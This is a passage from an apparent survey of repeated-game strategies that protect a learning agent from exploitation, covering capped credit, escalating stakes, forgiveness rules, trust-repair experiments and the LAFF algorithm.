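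The more serious problem is that mutual cooperation builds credit twice as fast as exploitation uses it up. After *k* cooperative rounds, the learner has enough credit to be exploited for 2*k* rounds. If the partner cooperates for 50 rounds and then defects for 100, and the learner keeps cooperating for as long as its credit lasts, the totals are:

| Partner's behaviour over 150 rounds | Partner's total | Learner's total |
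|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 450 | 450 |
| Cooperates 50 times, then defects 100 times | 650 | 150 |

The learner averages exactly 1 point a round, which is its safety value, so the guarantee has held. The manipulator averages 4.33, the most any partner can earn in this game without pushing the learner below that value. An extortioner's average approaches the same figure as it gets greedier.

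The guarantee was much more useful in rock-paper-scissors because a manipulator there loses points to build up the learner's credit. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the manipulator earns 3 points a round while building up the credit that it later uses up.

A learner doesn't have to use all its credit, so one whose model detects the betrayal will stop cooperating well before its credit runs out. But a large balance is no safeguard when the model is wrong. Damer and Gini saw this happen with an opponent that watched for 50 rounds and then best-responded to what it had seen. The 50 good rounds had built up "a very high risk factor", and the learners that relied on it didn't change their play until their slow prediction method had caught up. A rule that adjusted directly to its payoffs, without a model, reacted faster.

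### Capping the credit

The simplest remedy is to cap the learner's credit. With a cap of 3 points, a betrayal can make the learner lose about 3 points relative to its safety value before it has to stop cooperating, whether the betrayal comes after 50 good rounds or 5,000. The cap should reflect how large a loss the learner can tolerate, since a longer record of good behaviour doesn't rule out an imitator. If the stakes grow over time, the cap has to limit the points lost rather than the number of betrayals.

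A cap limits the damage from one sudden betrayal but not from a steady drain. A manipulator facing a cap of 3 can defect twice, cooperate once to restore the 2 points it used, and repeat this forever. It still averages 4.33 a round. The learner therefore also has to limit how fast mutual cooperation restores its credit. If the manipulator always uses all the credit available, the long-run averages are:

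| Credit restored by each round of mutual cooperation | Manipulator's average | Learner's average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.33 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.67 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 3.18 | 2.73 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 |

A rate of zero would remove the profit, but then a sincere partner's accidents would eventually use up the balance. If the partner defects by mistake one time in ten, the learner loses 1 point for every nine cooperative moves, so each of those moves has to restore more than 1/9 of a point for the balance to recover. At a rate of 0.2 the balance tends to recover, though an unlucky run can still exhaust it. At that rate, a manipulator that hides its defections among the accidents can average up to 3.33.

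Once the credit has run out, the partner can restore it only by cooperating while the learner defects. The rule restores 4 points for each such move, but it should restore no more than 1.5. By the threshold derived earlier, baiting does no better than honest cooperation if each such move allows at most one and a half defections.

### Safe but unfair

None of these limits gives the learner a fair share, because they measure its losses against what it would get under mutual defection. The extortioner described earlier, with a factor of 3, leaves a cooperating learner with 1.91 points a round. Under the original rule, the learner's credit grows by an average of 0.91 a round, so the limit never forces it to withdraw. The same is true in the trust game when the partner openly cooperates 51% of the time, because the learner still earns slightly more than its safety value.

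Measuring losses against a fair payoff instead would break the guarantee. No strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma secures 3 points a round, and constant defection can fall 2 points short of that. A learner with less than 2 points of credit would have no permitted strategy.

The safety value can also be far below what the learner could get from a partner that is merely selfish. Damer and Gini tested this in the Traveller's Dilemma, where each player names a number from 1 to 10 and both receive the lower number in points. If the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one gains an extra point and the other loses one. A learner that always names 1 gets at least 1 point. If it committed to naming 10, a selfish partner would do equally well by naming 9 or 10, and the learner would get 8 or 10. Against a partner that best-responded to its strategy, Safe Policy Selection gradually settled on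 naming 1.

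## Starting small and trusting again after a betrayal

A cap on credit limits how much the learner can lose from one betrayal. The learner still has to choose how fast to increase its exposure to a new partner and how soon to cooperate again with one that has defected.

### Stakes that grow with the record

Suppose each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma has a stake *s* that multiplies all four payoffs, and the learner never cooperates again after a defection. A partner that defects at stake *s* gains 2*s*, because it gets 5*s* instead of 3*s*. It then loses 2 points for every unit of later stake, because it gets 1 instead of 3. Without discounting, betrayal in round *t* of *N* doesn't pay if

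*s*(*t*) ≤ *s*(*t*+1) + … + *s*(*N*)

For other payoffs, the left side is multiplied by T − R and the right by R − P. If the stakes never fall, every round except the last meets this condition, since the next stake alone is at least as large as the current one. The last round never meets it, so when stakes rise, the largest stake is always exposed.

Here are three ways to spread 31 units over five rounds. The learner would get 93 points from steady mutual cooperation and can guarantee itself 31 by always defecting.

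| Stakes | Learner's total if the partner defects from the start | Learner's total if the partner defects only in the last round | Partner's gain from that last defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 | 15 | 90 | 2 |
| 6.2 in every round | 24.8 | 74.4 | 12.4 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 30 | 45 | 32 |

Starting small protects against a partner that defects early, and it gives up little. Against a patient manipulator, it is the worst of the three schedules because it offers the most to a partner that waits. In bust-out fraud, for example, a borrower repays reliably while the lender raises the credit limit, then borrows as much as possible and defaults.

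A learner that knows when the relationship will end can reduce its exposure by lowering the stakes beforehand. With stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, only the final stake of 1 is exposed. The learner can also limit how fast the stakes rise. If it has cooperated over earlier stakes totalling *B* and the partner then defects at stake *s*, the learner is 2*B* − *s* points above its safety value. After the first round, one betrayal can't take it below that value as long as each new stake is at most twice the total of the earlier ones. The stakes can still grow quickly under this limit, for example from 1 to 2, 6 and 18.

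When partners don't know which round will be their last, growing stakes make cooperation easier to sustain. Suppose there is a chance δ of another round after each one, and each stake is *g* times the one before. The expected total of later stakes is then at least as large as the current stake if *g*δ is at least one half. If stakes double each round, δ only has to be at least a quarter. But the stakes have to stop growing eventually, and from then on δ has to be at least one half, as in the ordinary repeated game.

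### What people do with a small start

Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, tested the idea by having 110 students each play 20 two-stage Prisoner's Dilemmas, with a new partner every time. At a stake of *x*, mutual cooperation paid each player 3*x* and mutual defection paid each *x*, while a lone defector got 4*x* and the cooperator nothing. The stakes in the two stages always added up to 10, and a computer chose the split at random.

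| Share of the stakes in stage 2 | Cooperated in stage 1 | Cooperated in stage 2 | Average joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 38% | 27.5 |
| 50% | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 60% | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 90% | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |

Joint payoffs could range from 20 to 60, so even the best split achieved less than a third of the possible gain. A curve fitted to all the games put the best share to hold back for stage 2 at about 65%. Holding back more made players cooperate more in stage 1 but less in stage 2. With 90% held back, a cooperative first move was very weak evidence about the second. Both players cooperated in stage 1 in 232 of the games with something at stake in both stages, but both cooperated again in stage 2 in only 26 of those. Andreoni and Samuelson had warned that low early stakes also reduce what a player gives up by cooperating first in order to exploit the partner later.

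In a follow-up, *Building Rational Cooperation On Their Own*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018) let the players themselves propose how to split the stakes between the two stages. The computer picked one of each pair's two proposals at random. The share of players who usually proposed putting more of the stakes in the second stage rose from 36% in the first six of 20 games to 54% in the last six. In a separate session of 40 games, it rose from 45% to 64%.

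In the last ten of the 20 games, players who chose their own splits earned about 10% more than those with random splits. Some of the extra earnings came from choosing better splits. But when the split was fairly even, with 40% to 60% in the second stage, joint payoffs were 19% higher if the players had chosen it than if the computer had imposed it. Andreoni and colleagues suspect that players treated a sensible proposal as a sign of good character. That would be risky with a manipulator, who can make the same proposal just as easily.

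### Raise-the-stakes

In many relationships the players can choose how much to contribute, so a partner can cheat a little at a time. In 1998, Roberts and Sherratt proposed a strategy for this case called raise-the-stakes. A player using it starts with a small contribution and gives a little more each time the partner matches or exceeds the player's last contribution. If the partner gives less, the player drops to the partner's level. In their simulations, this strategy led to cooperation even though some of the other strategies involved cheating.

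People do something similar. In *The development of cooperative relationships*, volunteers increased their donations over successive rounds and tended to match changes in their partners' donations. Van den Bergh and Dewitte, in *The robustness of the "Raise-The-Stakes" strategy*, then tested how people respond to a partner that gives slightly less than they do. They gave 57 students ten coins in each of ten rounds and doubled every coin a student gave away. The students didn't know that their partner was a program. One version matched the student's previous gift, and another gave one coin fewer.

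The students raised their gifts to the matching program and lowered them to the one that slightly undercut them. The undercutting program earned an average of 131 coins, compared with 165 for the matching one. Unlike the simulated strategy, people in both experiments started with gifts well above the minimum, which gives a partner more to take in the first round.

Van den Bergh and Dewitte note that Killingback and Doebeli had questioned the strategy's robustness. One weakness is that whoever raises first is left at a disadvantage. Students facing the matching program earned 162.6 coins, while the program earned 165.1. A player that always waited for the other to raise would do slightly better than its partner, and if such players spread, contributions could stop growing. *Evolutionary dynamics of the continuous iterated prisoner's dilemma* finds a similar weakness in a generous strategy,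 whose equilibrium point can always be invaded by uncooperative strategies.

Noise is a second problem. When Van den Bergh and Dewitte warned students that the network might garble some moves, the students became less willing to raise their gifts, even though the program didn't alter any moves. Volunteers in Fudenberg and colleagues' study, however, became more forgiving when errors were possible. The two results needn't conflict, since forgiving a partner's lapse is different from risking more oneself.

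The experiment didn't include a partner that matched every increase and then gave nothing. Suppose the learner starts with one coin and adds one each round, and a manipulator matches it up to nine. When the learner gives all ten, the manipulator keeps its own ten and receives 20, for a total of 30. If the learner then starts again from one coin and the manipulator repeats the cycle, the manipulator averages 16.5 coins a round, less than the 20 it would earn if both players kept giving all ten. The slow climb makes repeated betrayal less profitable than steady cooperation, but a manipulator that leaves after the first betrayal still gets 10 coins more in that round than it would have by cooperating.

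### Three rules for forgiving a defection

After a defection, tit-for-tat resumes cooperation once the partner has cooperated once. Three related rules differ in what they require.

Generous tit-for-tat leaves a fixed share of defections unpunished, so the learner sometimes keeps cooperating without requiring anything of the partner. In the standard prisoner's dilemma that share should be at most one third, because above that a partner would gain on average by defecting. A partner that defects once and then cooperates gains 2 points in the first round and loses 3 in the next unless the learner forgives it.

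Contrite tit-for-tat keeps track of which player is in the wrong. A player who defects without provocation is in the wrong until they cooperate once. If a contrite player defects by accident, it doesn't retaliate when its partner defects in return. It responds to a partner's unprovoked defections exactly as tit-for-tat does, so it also requires one cooperative move from the partner before it cooperates again.

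Gradual, which Beaufils, Delahaye and Mathieu introduced in *Our Meeting With Gradual*, requires the partner to wait. It defects once after the partner's first defection, twice after the second, and so on. After each punishment, it cooperates twice, whatever the partner does in the meantime. If the partner defects in the second of those rounds, Gradual begins a new, longer punishment.

The table gives both players' totals for each rule over 12 rounds, with the learner's total first. The convert defects for four rounds and cooperates from then on. The second partner plays tit-for-tat but defects once by mistake in round 4. The baiter defects whenever it expects the learner to cooperate, and cooperates during a punishment only if doing so helps end the punishment. If both players always cooperated, each would earn 36.

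| Learner's rule | Sincere convert | Partner that errs once | Repeat baiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous tit-for-tat (forgives one time in three) | 27.3, 34 | 31.4, 36.4 | 26, 36 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 29, 29 | 29, 34 | 30, 30 |
| Gradual | 29, 34 | 32, 37 | 6, 36 |

The convert makes at most one unrewarded move under the first two rules and two under Gradual. The gap would be much wider after a longer history. If the partner had defected for 1,000 rounds, Gradual would be in its 43rd punishment, which lasts 43 rounds, while tit-for-tat would still return to cooperation after one cooperative move.

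Contrition doesn't help the learner when the partner defects by mistake, because the learner isn't the one that erred. The two then alternate defections for the rest of the game, as two tit-for-tat players would. If the partner were also contrite, it would accept the learner's retaliation, and both would finish on 35. Gradual ends the exchange even if the partner isn't contrite. It cooperates twice after punishing, and it doesn't retaliate when the partner answers the punishment by defecting on the first of those moves.

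Gradual does very badly against the baiter over 12 rounds because its early punishments are short. The baiter defects throughout and earns as much as an honest partner. In a long game, the punishments grow long enough to lower the baiter's earnings. Beaufils and colleagues report that a constant defector earned 1,340 points from Gradual in 1,000 rounds, or 1.34 a round.

A cleverer manipulator would stop earlier. It gains 2 points from its *n*th betrayal of Gradual, loses 2*n* during the punishment, and can gain another 2 by defecting on the first of the two cooperative moves that follow, because Gradual ignores that defection. The net gain is 4 − 2*n*, so the first betrayal gains 2 points, the second breaks even, and every later one loses points. In a long game, this kind of baiting can't gain more than 2 points in total. Tit-for-tat is stricter at first, since a partner that defects once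 and then returns to cooperation loses a point.

Beaufils and colleagues put Gradual in a tournament of 12 strategies, where it scored 33,416 points to tit-for-tat's 31,411. Of that 2,005-point lead, 1,593 points came from matches against a random player and two players that repeated a fixed cycle, none of which respond to their partner's moves. Another 496 came from matches against a version of tit-for-tat that opens with a defection, while Gradual scored 84 fewer points than tit-for-tat against constant defection. The tournament shows that Gradual is good at giving up on unresponsive partners and ending cycles of retaliation, but it included no partner that waited for Gradual's trust before betraying it.

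### What restored people's trust

Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, studied how people respond when a partner who has let them down starts to behave well. In each of seven rounds, 262 participants could keep $6 or pass it to a partner, which tripled it to $18. The partner was scripted to return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later one. Even participants who kept the money found out what the partner would have returned.

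Half the participants also received a false promise of $12 before each of the first two rounds. Before the third round, the partner sent a promise to return $9 every time, an apology, both, or neither.

Good conduct alone restored trust among participants who had received no false promises. Among those who had received false promises and no later message, the chance of passing the money was 36 percentage points lower in round 6, after three rounds of good returns. Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust never fully recovers from deception, even with a promise, an apology and consistent good conduct. They reach "never" by extrapolating from a few rounds, but the gap they measured was large and showed no sign of closing.

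They think this happened because the lie made the bad returns look deliberate. They also describe an experiment in which Kim and colleagues had people judge a job candidate accused of filing an incorrect tax return. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the candidate was accused of incompetence, but less when the accusation was dishonesty.

A promise sped up recovery. It raised the chance of passing in round 3 by 58 percentage points, before the partner had returned anything. By round 6 the effect had shrunk to 7 points, as participants without a promise caught up. After earlier false promises, the new promise had almost no effect in round 3. The apology on its own had no clear effect.

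These results are mixed for a manipulator. A one-sentence promise that required no sacrifice won back many people after two rounds of getting nothing. The second false promise also raised the chance of passing in round 2 by 35 percentage points, although the partner had just broken the first. A manipulator that has made no promises can therefore use one to regain trust sooner, but one caught lying loses that option. The partner never betrayed anyone after round 2, so the results can't show how a second betrayal would affect trust. A learner could avoid the problem by ignoring promises and counting only actions that require the partner to give something up. Schweitzer and colleagues mention an earlier Prisoner's Dilemma experiment by Gibson, Bottom and Murnighan in which offers of penance, along with apologies, helped to restore cooperation.

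### Withdrawing quickly and returning slowly

The two-delay model favours a learner that withdraws after few defections and returns only after several cooperative moves. *A Continuous Dilemma* provides some experimental support for quick withdrawal. Players could change their moves at any time during a 60-second game, and the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90% in most cases. When the researchers divided the game into eight periods, players cooperated less than half as much. But faster play also let players return to cooperation sooner, so the experiment doesn't show that quick withdrawal works best with a slow return.

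The slow return has a cost that falls mainly on honest partners. Suppose a sincere partner defects by mistake one time in ten and keeps cooperating through its punishments, and the learner withdraws after a single defection:

| Cooperative moves required | Learner's average | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.89 | 2.89 |
| 4 | 3.29 | 2.25 |

The stricter learner earns more because its partner makes more unrewarded moves. A rule meant to prevent exploitation can therefore let the learner mildly exploit its partner, and gives the learner a reason to require more than it needs to stay safe. Adaptive forgetting in reputation scores is similarly harsh on honest but error-prone partners.

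If both players use such a rule, one accidental defection can end cooperation for good. Suppose each player stops cooperating after one defection and resumes only after the other has cooperated four times. If one player defects by mistake, the other retaliates. The first player then stops cooperating too, and each waits for the other to cooperate four times. They need something like contrition, in which the player that defected first accepts its punishment and doesn't count it as a new offence. This works only if both players agree on who defected first.

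Two Gradual players avoid the deadlock. Their punishments overlap, and the two cooperative moves that follow restore cooperation. But each accident makes the next punishment a round longer, and neither player resets its count. If accidents happen about every ten rounds, by the tenth accident the punishment lasts until the next accident.

Where players can vary the stakes, the learner can resume cooperation at once but at a lower stake. Suppose the partner defects at the usual stake *s* and gains an extra 2*s* points. In each round of mutual cooperation at a lower stake, the partner then earns 3 points less for every unit by which the stake falls short of *s*. These shortfalls must add up to two thirds of *s* to cancel the gain, so one round at a third of the usual stake is enough. If the partner hasn't reformed, the learner risks only a third as much in that round. A partner that has reformed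 earns something from its first cooperative move, and two players who both follow this rule don't end up waiting for each other. However, the learner gives up the 5 points it would have collected by defecting while the partner cooperated.

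## Making exploitation unprofitable

Limits on credit and stakes reduce what a learner can lose, but most of them still let a partner openly claim nearly all the gains. A learner can also change its partner's incentives by following a policy that makes exploitation earn the partner less than fair dealing. In *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, DiGiovanni and Tewari designed an algorithm that does this and still adapts to several kinds of partner.

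### Leaders, followers and bullies

A follower learns how its partner behaves and plays the best response. A leader keeps to one rule and lets its partner adapt. It plays its part of a chosen outcome as long as the partner does the same, and retaliates against any deviation so that the partner gains nothing from it. A bully is a leader that picks the outcome best for itself. *Non-myopic learning in repeated stochastic games* (2014) traces the leader and follower ideas to work by Littman and Stone in 2001.

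DiGiovanni and Tewari's example is a game of Chicken (the learner's payoff comes first):

| | Partner yields | Partner insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner yields** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 1 |
| **Learner insists** | 1, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

If the partner knows that the learner is a follower, it can insist in every round. The learner's best response is to yield, so it gets 0.25 and the partner gets 1. If they took turns insisting, each would average 0.625. A better forecast wouldn't help the learner, since it already predicts the partner correctly, and a limit on losses wouldn't help either, since 0.25 is its safety value. *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (2022) shows that in other games a follower's average against an optimal leader can be arbitrarily worse than its payoff in a single round, though not in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

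Suppose the learner instead tosses a public coin each round to decide whose turn it is to insist, and follows the result whatever the partner does. A partner that goes along with this averages 0.625. A partner that always insists gets 1 on its own turns and 0 on the learner's, so it averages 0.5. Bullying is no longer profitable, but while it lasts the learner averages only 0.125.

### A fair share that the learner can enforce

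Taking turns is this game's egalitarian bargaining solution, the one that maximizes the smaller of the two players' gains above their safety values. Here both players gain 0.375.

A leader can enforce an outcome only if deviating costs the partner more than it gains. DiGiovanni and Tewari call an outcome enforceable with *K* rounds of punishment if

*K*(*u* − *v*) ≥ *r* + ε

where *u* is the partner's average payoff from the outcome, *v* is its safety value, *r* is the most it can gain from one deviation, and ε is a small positive margin. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, the egalitarian solution is mutual cooperation, so *u* = 3, *v* = 1 and *r* = 2. One round of punishment would only cancel the gain, so the leader needs two. It also needs two in the trust game, where *u* = 1, *v* = 0 and *r* = 1. In Chicken it needs none, because a player who breaks the turn-taking immediately loses at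 least 0.25.

The leader punishes until the partner has kept to the fair outcome for the full required period. In the two-delay model, two rounds of punishment correspond to *m* = 1 and *n* = 2. A partner who baits repeatedly would average 1.67 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, compared with 3 for honest cooperation, and 0.67 in the trust game, compared with 1.

The same leader also makes open demands unprofitable. In the trust game, a partner that cooperates at random 51% of the time earns 1.49 a round from a follower. A leader that stays out for two rounds after every defection would trust this partner only about a quarter of the time, which cuts the partner's average to about 0.39. The extortioner with a factor of 3 would end up in permanent mutual defection with this leader, earning 1 instead of 3.73. The learner would also earn 1, instead of the 1.91 it could have had by giving in.

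DiGiovanni and Tewari define non-exploitability for partners whose fixed rule reacts only to the last *K* rounds. Such a partner is exploitative if the learner's best response earns clearly less than a fairness threshold, and if the partner would get more than its fair share from a learner that played safe. An algorithm is non-exploitable if exploitative partners can't beat their fair share by any fixed amount per round in the long run. Formally, their regret against any target above the fair share grows in proportion to the length of the game. The definition doesn't require exploiters to earn less than their fair share.

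### The LAFF algorithm

DiGiovanni and Tewari's algorithm is called LAFF, for Lead and Follow Fairly. It works through six stages, starting with the most ambitious target:

| Stage | What LAFF does | Average it needs to stay in the stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follows | Bully value |
| 2 | Leads as a bully | Bully value |
| 3 | Follows | Fair share |
| 4 | Leads towards the fair outcome | Fair share |
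| 5 | Follows | Safety value |
| 6 | Plays safe | None |

The bully value is the most that LAFF could enforce on a partner willing to accept anything. After each block of rounds, LAFF checks whether its average payoff since the stage began is below the target minus an allowance for chance and learning time. The allowance shrinks as the stage goes on. If the average is too low, LAFF moves to the next stage and never returns to an earlier one.

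LAFF checks for exploitation more often than this, every 100 rounds if a block is 10,000 rounds long. When following, it checks whether its own average is below the fairness threshold by more than an allowance. If so, it leads towards the fair outcome instead, in that stage and in any later stage where it would have followed. When playing safe, it checks whether the partner's average is above the partner's fair share or too close to it. If so, it leads towards the fair outcome for the rest of the game.

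Unlike grim trigger, this punishment can end if the partner genuinely changes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner that LAFF is punishing can return to fair terms by cooperating for two rounds.

In stage 2, LAFF bullies partners that accept anything. DiGiovanni and Tewari count this as a strength because it earns the learner more, but it means the algorithm protects only its own user from exploitation.

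### What LAFF guarantees

The first guarantee is low regret against each of these kinds of partner, where the benchmark depends on the partner:

| Partner | Average that LAFF approaches |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule reacting to the last *K* rounds, against which the learner can earn a fair payoff | Best-response payoff |
| Follower that accepts anything | Bully value |
| Follower that accepts only a fair share | Fair share |
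| Any other partner that earns clearly less than its fair share when LAFF plays safe | Safety value |

With high probability, LAFF's regret over *T* rounds is on the order of *T*^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, which is the same order as for the Q-learning method it uses to follow. With payoffs between 0 and 1, *T*^(2/3) is about 3,400 points over 200,000 rounds, but the constants can make the regret much larger. Allowing for longer punishments slows learning considerably, because the learner has to distinguish every possible record of the last *K* rounds, including the coin tosses. If each player has two actions, raising *K* from 2 to 5 increases the number of records from about a thousand to about four million, which multiplies the bound by 16.

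The second guarantee is non-exploitability, which holds if a fair outcome is enforceable. The two guarantees conflict when a partner benefits from the learner's safe play. LAFF punishes such a partner even if this lowers LAFF's own average reward below its safety value, as in the game of Chicken.

### LAFF in a tournament

DiGiovanni and Tewari tested LAFF against seven other algorithms in 11 two-player games, with payoffs between 0 and 1. They ran 50 trials of 200,000 rounds for each pairing. The results for a bully in the role of first player were:

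| Bully's partner | Bully's average | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, a follower | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| S++, which switches between leading and following | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Fictitious play | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| A forgiving form of tit-for-tat | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| LAFF | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Another bully | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Someone who expects to meet LAFF therefore does badly by choosing the bully. LAFF would average 0.77 in the same role, the best result of any algorithm, though another averaged 0.76. But the table also shows that LAFF earned less by resisting the bully than Q-learning did by giving in.

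For this reason the tournament has two stable pairings. If both users choose LAFF, neither gains by switching, and the same is true if one chooses the bully and the other Q-learning. DiGiovanni and Tewari think users would find it easier to settle on LAFF, because they wouldn't have to agree on who gets to be the bully.

In most games LAFF's regret eventually levelled off, while the bully's kept growing. In three games, however, LAFF's regret kept growing against a follower and against the forgiving tit-for-tat player. The researchers suspect this was caused by the settings of the switching tests, which they had tuned on four other games. LAFF also took over the population in an evolutionary simulation that scored each algorithm by the worse of its averages in the two roles, which favours algorithms that do well in both.

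### Whether the threat deters anyone

Deterrence works only if the partner's designer knows the learner's policy before choosing a strategy. If a bully commits without knowing about LAFF, both sides get less. In Chicken, the bully gets 0.5 instead of 1, and the learner gets 0.125 instead of 0.25. A learner may benefit from hiding its payoffs, but it has to make its rule public if it relies on deterrence.

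The threat to punish a bully also has to be credible. Once the bully has irrevocably committed, the learner would earn more by yielding, so if the learner's owner can override the punishment, the bully's designer may expect the owner to do so. The threat is more credible if the owner can't intervene, but the bully's designer can make the same kind of commitment, and may do so first.

Punishing can be worthwhile even if it deters only some partners. Suppose every partner would bully a known follower in Chicken, leaving it with a payoff of 0.25. A learner that insists on taking turns gets 0.625 from each partner it deters and 0.125 from each one it doesn't, so it does better than the follower if it deters more than a quarter of them.

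LAFF also needs to see its partner's moves and know both players' payoffs. Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, study learners that see only their own moves and payoffs. They prove that for any such learning rule that leads a group to the highest total payoff, there is a game in which some player gains by switching to a different rule. Under one well-known rule, a player can make its own payoff count for more in the total that the group maximises by changing one parameter.

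### Disagreement about what is fair

Punishment can destroy cooperation between two well-meaning agents that have different ideas of a fair share. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, use a game in which two players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. They get 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, 2 each if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose differently. Four reasonable standards of fairness give four different answers:

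| Standard | How often they choose Bach | First player's average | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | Always | 4 | 1 |
| Highest product | Half the time | 3 | 1.5 |
| Egalitarian bargaining solution | 2/9 of the time | 2.44 | 1.78 |
| Highest minimum | Never | 2 | 2 |

If the second player used LAFF with its threshold at 1.78, it would treat a partner that proposed a fair coin toss as an exploiter. If one player insists on Bach and the other on Stravinsky, both get nothing. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes the same point about more realistic settings, where an outcome that one agent considers fair can look like exploitation to another, even if all the payoffs are public.

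Stastny and colleagues found that learning methods that produce cooperation in simpler games failed in games like this one. Agents that could play by more than one standard cooperated much more, but this flexibility makes an agent easier to exploit. If the second player lowers its threshold to 1.5 to accommodate the coin toss, any partner can limit its payoff to 1.5. DiGiovanni and Tewari acknowledge that a fixed threshold may prevent cooperation with partners that follow other reasonable standards.

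### Baiting below the trigger

The guarantee against exploiters doesn't cover a partner that cooperates for thousands of rounds and then defects, because its behaviour depends on more than the last *K* rounds. Such a partner might also try to keep the learner's average just high enough to avoid punishment.

Baiting earns the partner little in a long game if LAFF sets its threshold at the fair share. The fair outcome is efficient, so while the learner averages at least its fair share, the partner can't average more than its own. Any extra gain has to come from the allowance in the test. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the partner gains at most 2 points for every 3 the learner loses. An allowance of 0.3 points a round would let the partner defect one time in ten and average 3.2 points.

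Unlike the bounded-credit rule, LAFF measures losses relative to the fair share, so ordinary cooperation doesn't build up credit. A long friendly phase still helps the baiter a little, because the total allowed loss grows as the number of rounds to the power 2/3, making it about four times as large after eight times as many friendly rounds.

Once LAFF is leading towards the fair outcome, the limit on earnings applies to every partner, including a baiter. Over 200,000 rounds with payoffs between 0 and 1, the partner is very unlikely to earn more than 0.02 a round above its fair share.

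The protection is much weaker in short games, where the allowance is large. DiGiovanni and Tewari call this one of the main limitations of their approach. The guarantees also assume the stakes stay the same, so they don't protect the learner from a single betrayal when the stakes are much higher than usual.

LAFF can also fail to resume cooperation with a partner that reforms. In the trust game, a baiter that repeatedly cooperates for two rounds and then defects leaves LAFF with an average payoff of −1/3. This is below LAFF's safety value of 0, so it eventually reaches stage 6 and stays out. The partner then earns nothing, and a payoff of zero never triggers a return to the fair outcome, even if the partner cooperates from then on.

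### Learning rules with regard for the other player

LAFF is selfish and enforces fairness only because doing so raises its own payoff. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck et al., 2022) tested a learner that has fairness as an objective in itself. In the paper's simulations, players repeatedly consider small random changes to their strategies. A selfish learner accepts a change if the change raises its own payoff. A fairness-mediated team learner uses one of two other criteria, accepting a change if it raises the two players' total payoff or if it narrows the gap between their payoffs. It uses the first criterion with probability exp(−*d*²/2σ²), where *d* is the current gap and σ is its tolerance for inequality. With σ = 0.1, this probability is 61% at a gap of 0.1 and about 1% at a gap of 0.3.

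In a Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, only about 6% of pairs of selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation. Most pairs did when one player was a team learner, which aims both to raise the total payoff and to limit the gap between the players. If both players start by defecting, the team learner begins to cooperate occasionally to raise the total. It then moves towards cooperating only when its partner does, which limits the gap. Once that makes cooperation the partner's best response, a selfish partner learns to cooperate too. The team learner needs both aims, because a learner that aimed only to raise the total ended up cooperating unconditionally with a defector, and one that aimed only for equality ended up with low payoffs.

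McAvoy and colleagues then let the learning rules compete. Selfish learning won if players had fewer than about 20 chances to revise their strategies, but after about 60, even a small group of team learners could displace it. Team learners never earned more than their selfish partners. They could still spread because a team learner earned more with a selfish partner than selfish learners earned with each other.

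Selfish learning can still persist in some games, including DiGiovanni and Tewari's version of Chicken. Two selfish learners there tend to reach an efficient outcome in which one always yields, and the simulation rewards average payoffs regardless of how unequally they are divided. The selfish partners in these simulations accept whatever improves their payoff and never plan a betrayal, so the results don't show how a team learner would fare against a baiter.

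McAvoy and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people played 60 rounds against a program without knowing what it was. Cooperating every time would have earned them the most against either a generous program or an extortionate one. In both cases they cooperated 31% of the time at first, but by the end this had risen to 85% with the generous program and only 33% with the extortionate one. The difference disappeared when people knew they were playing a computer.

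Refusing to give in can make extortion unprofitable. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, describe fixed strategies against which an extortioner earns less the more it demands. One example is a generous rule that keeps the learner's shortfall from the cooperative payoff of 3 at twice the partner's:

| Extortion factor | Extortioner's average | Learner's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fair) | 3 | 3 |
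| 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.4 |

An extortioner that adjusts its factor to earn more will therefore end up offering a fair split. If the extortioner keeps its factor at 3, the learner earns less than the 1.91 it would have earned by giving in. The learner also has to keep its strategy fixed while the extortioner adapts, so it cannot respond to other kinds of partner.
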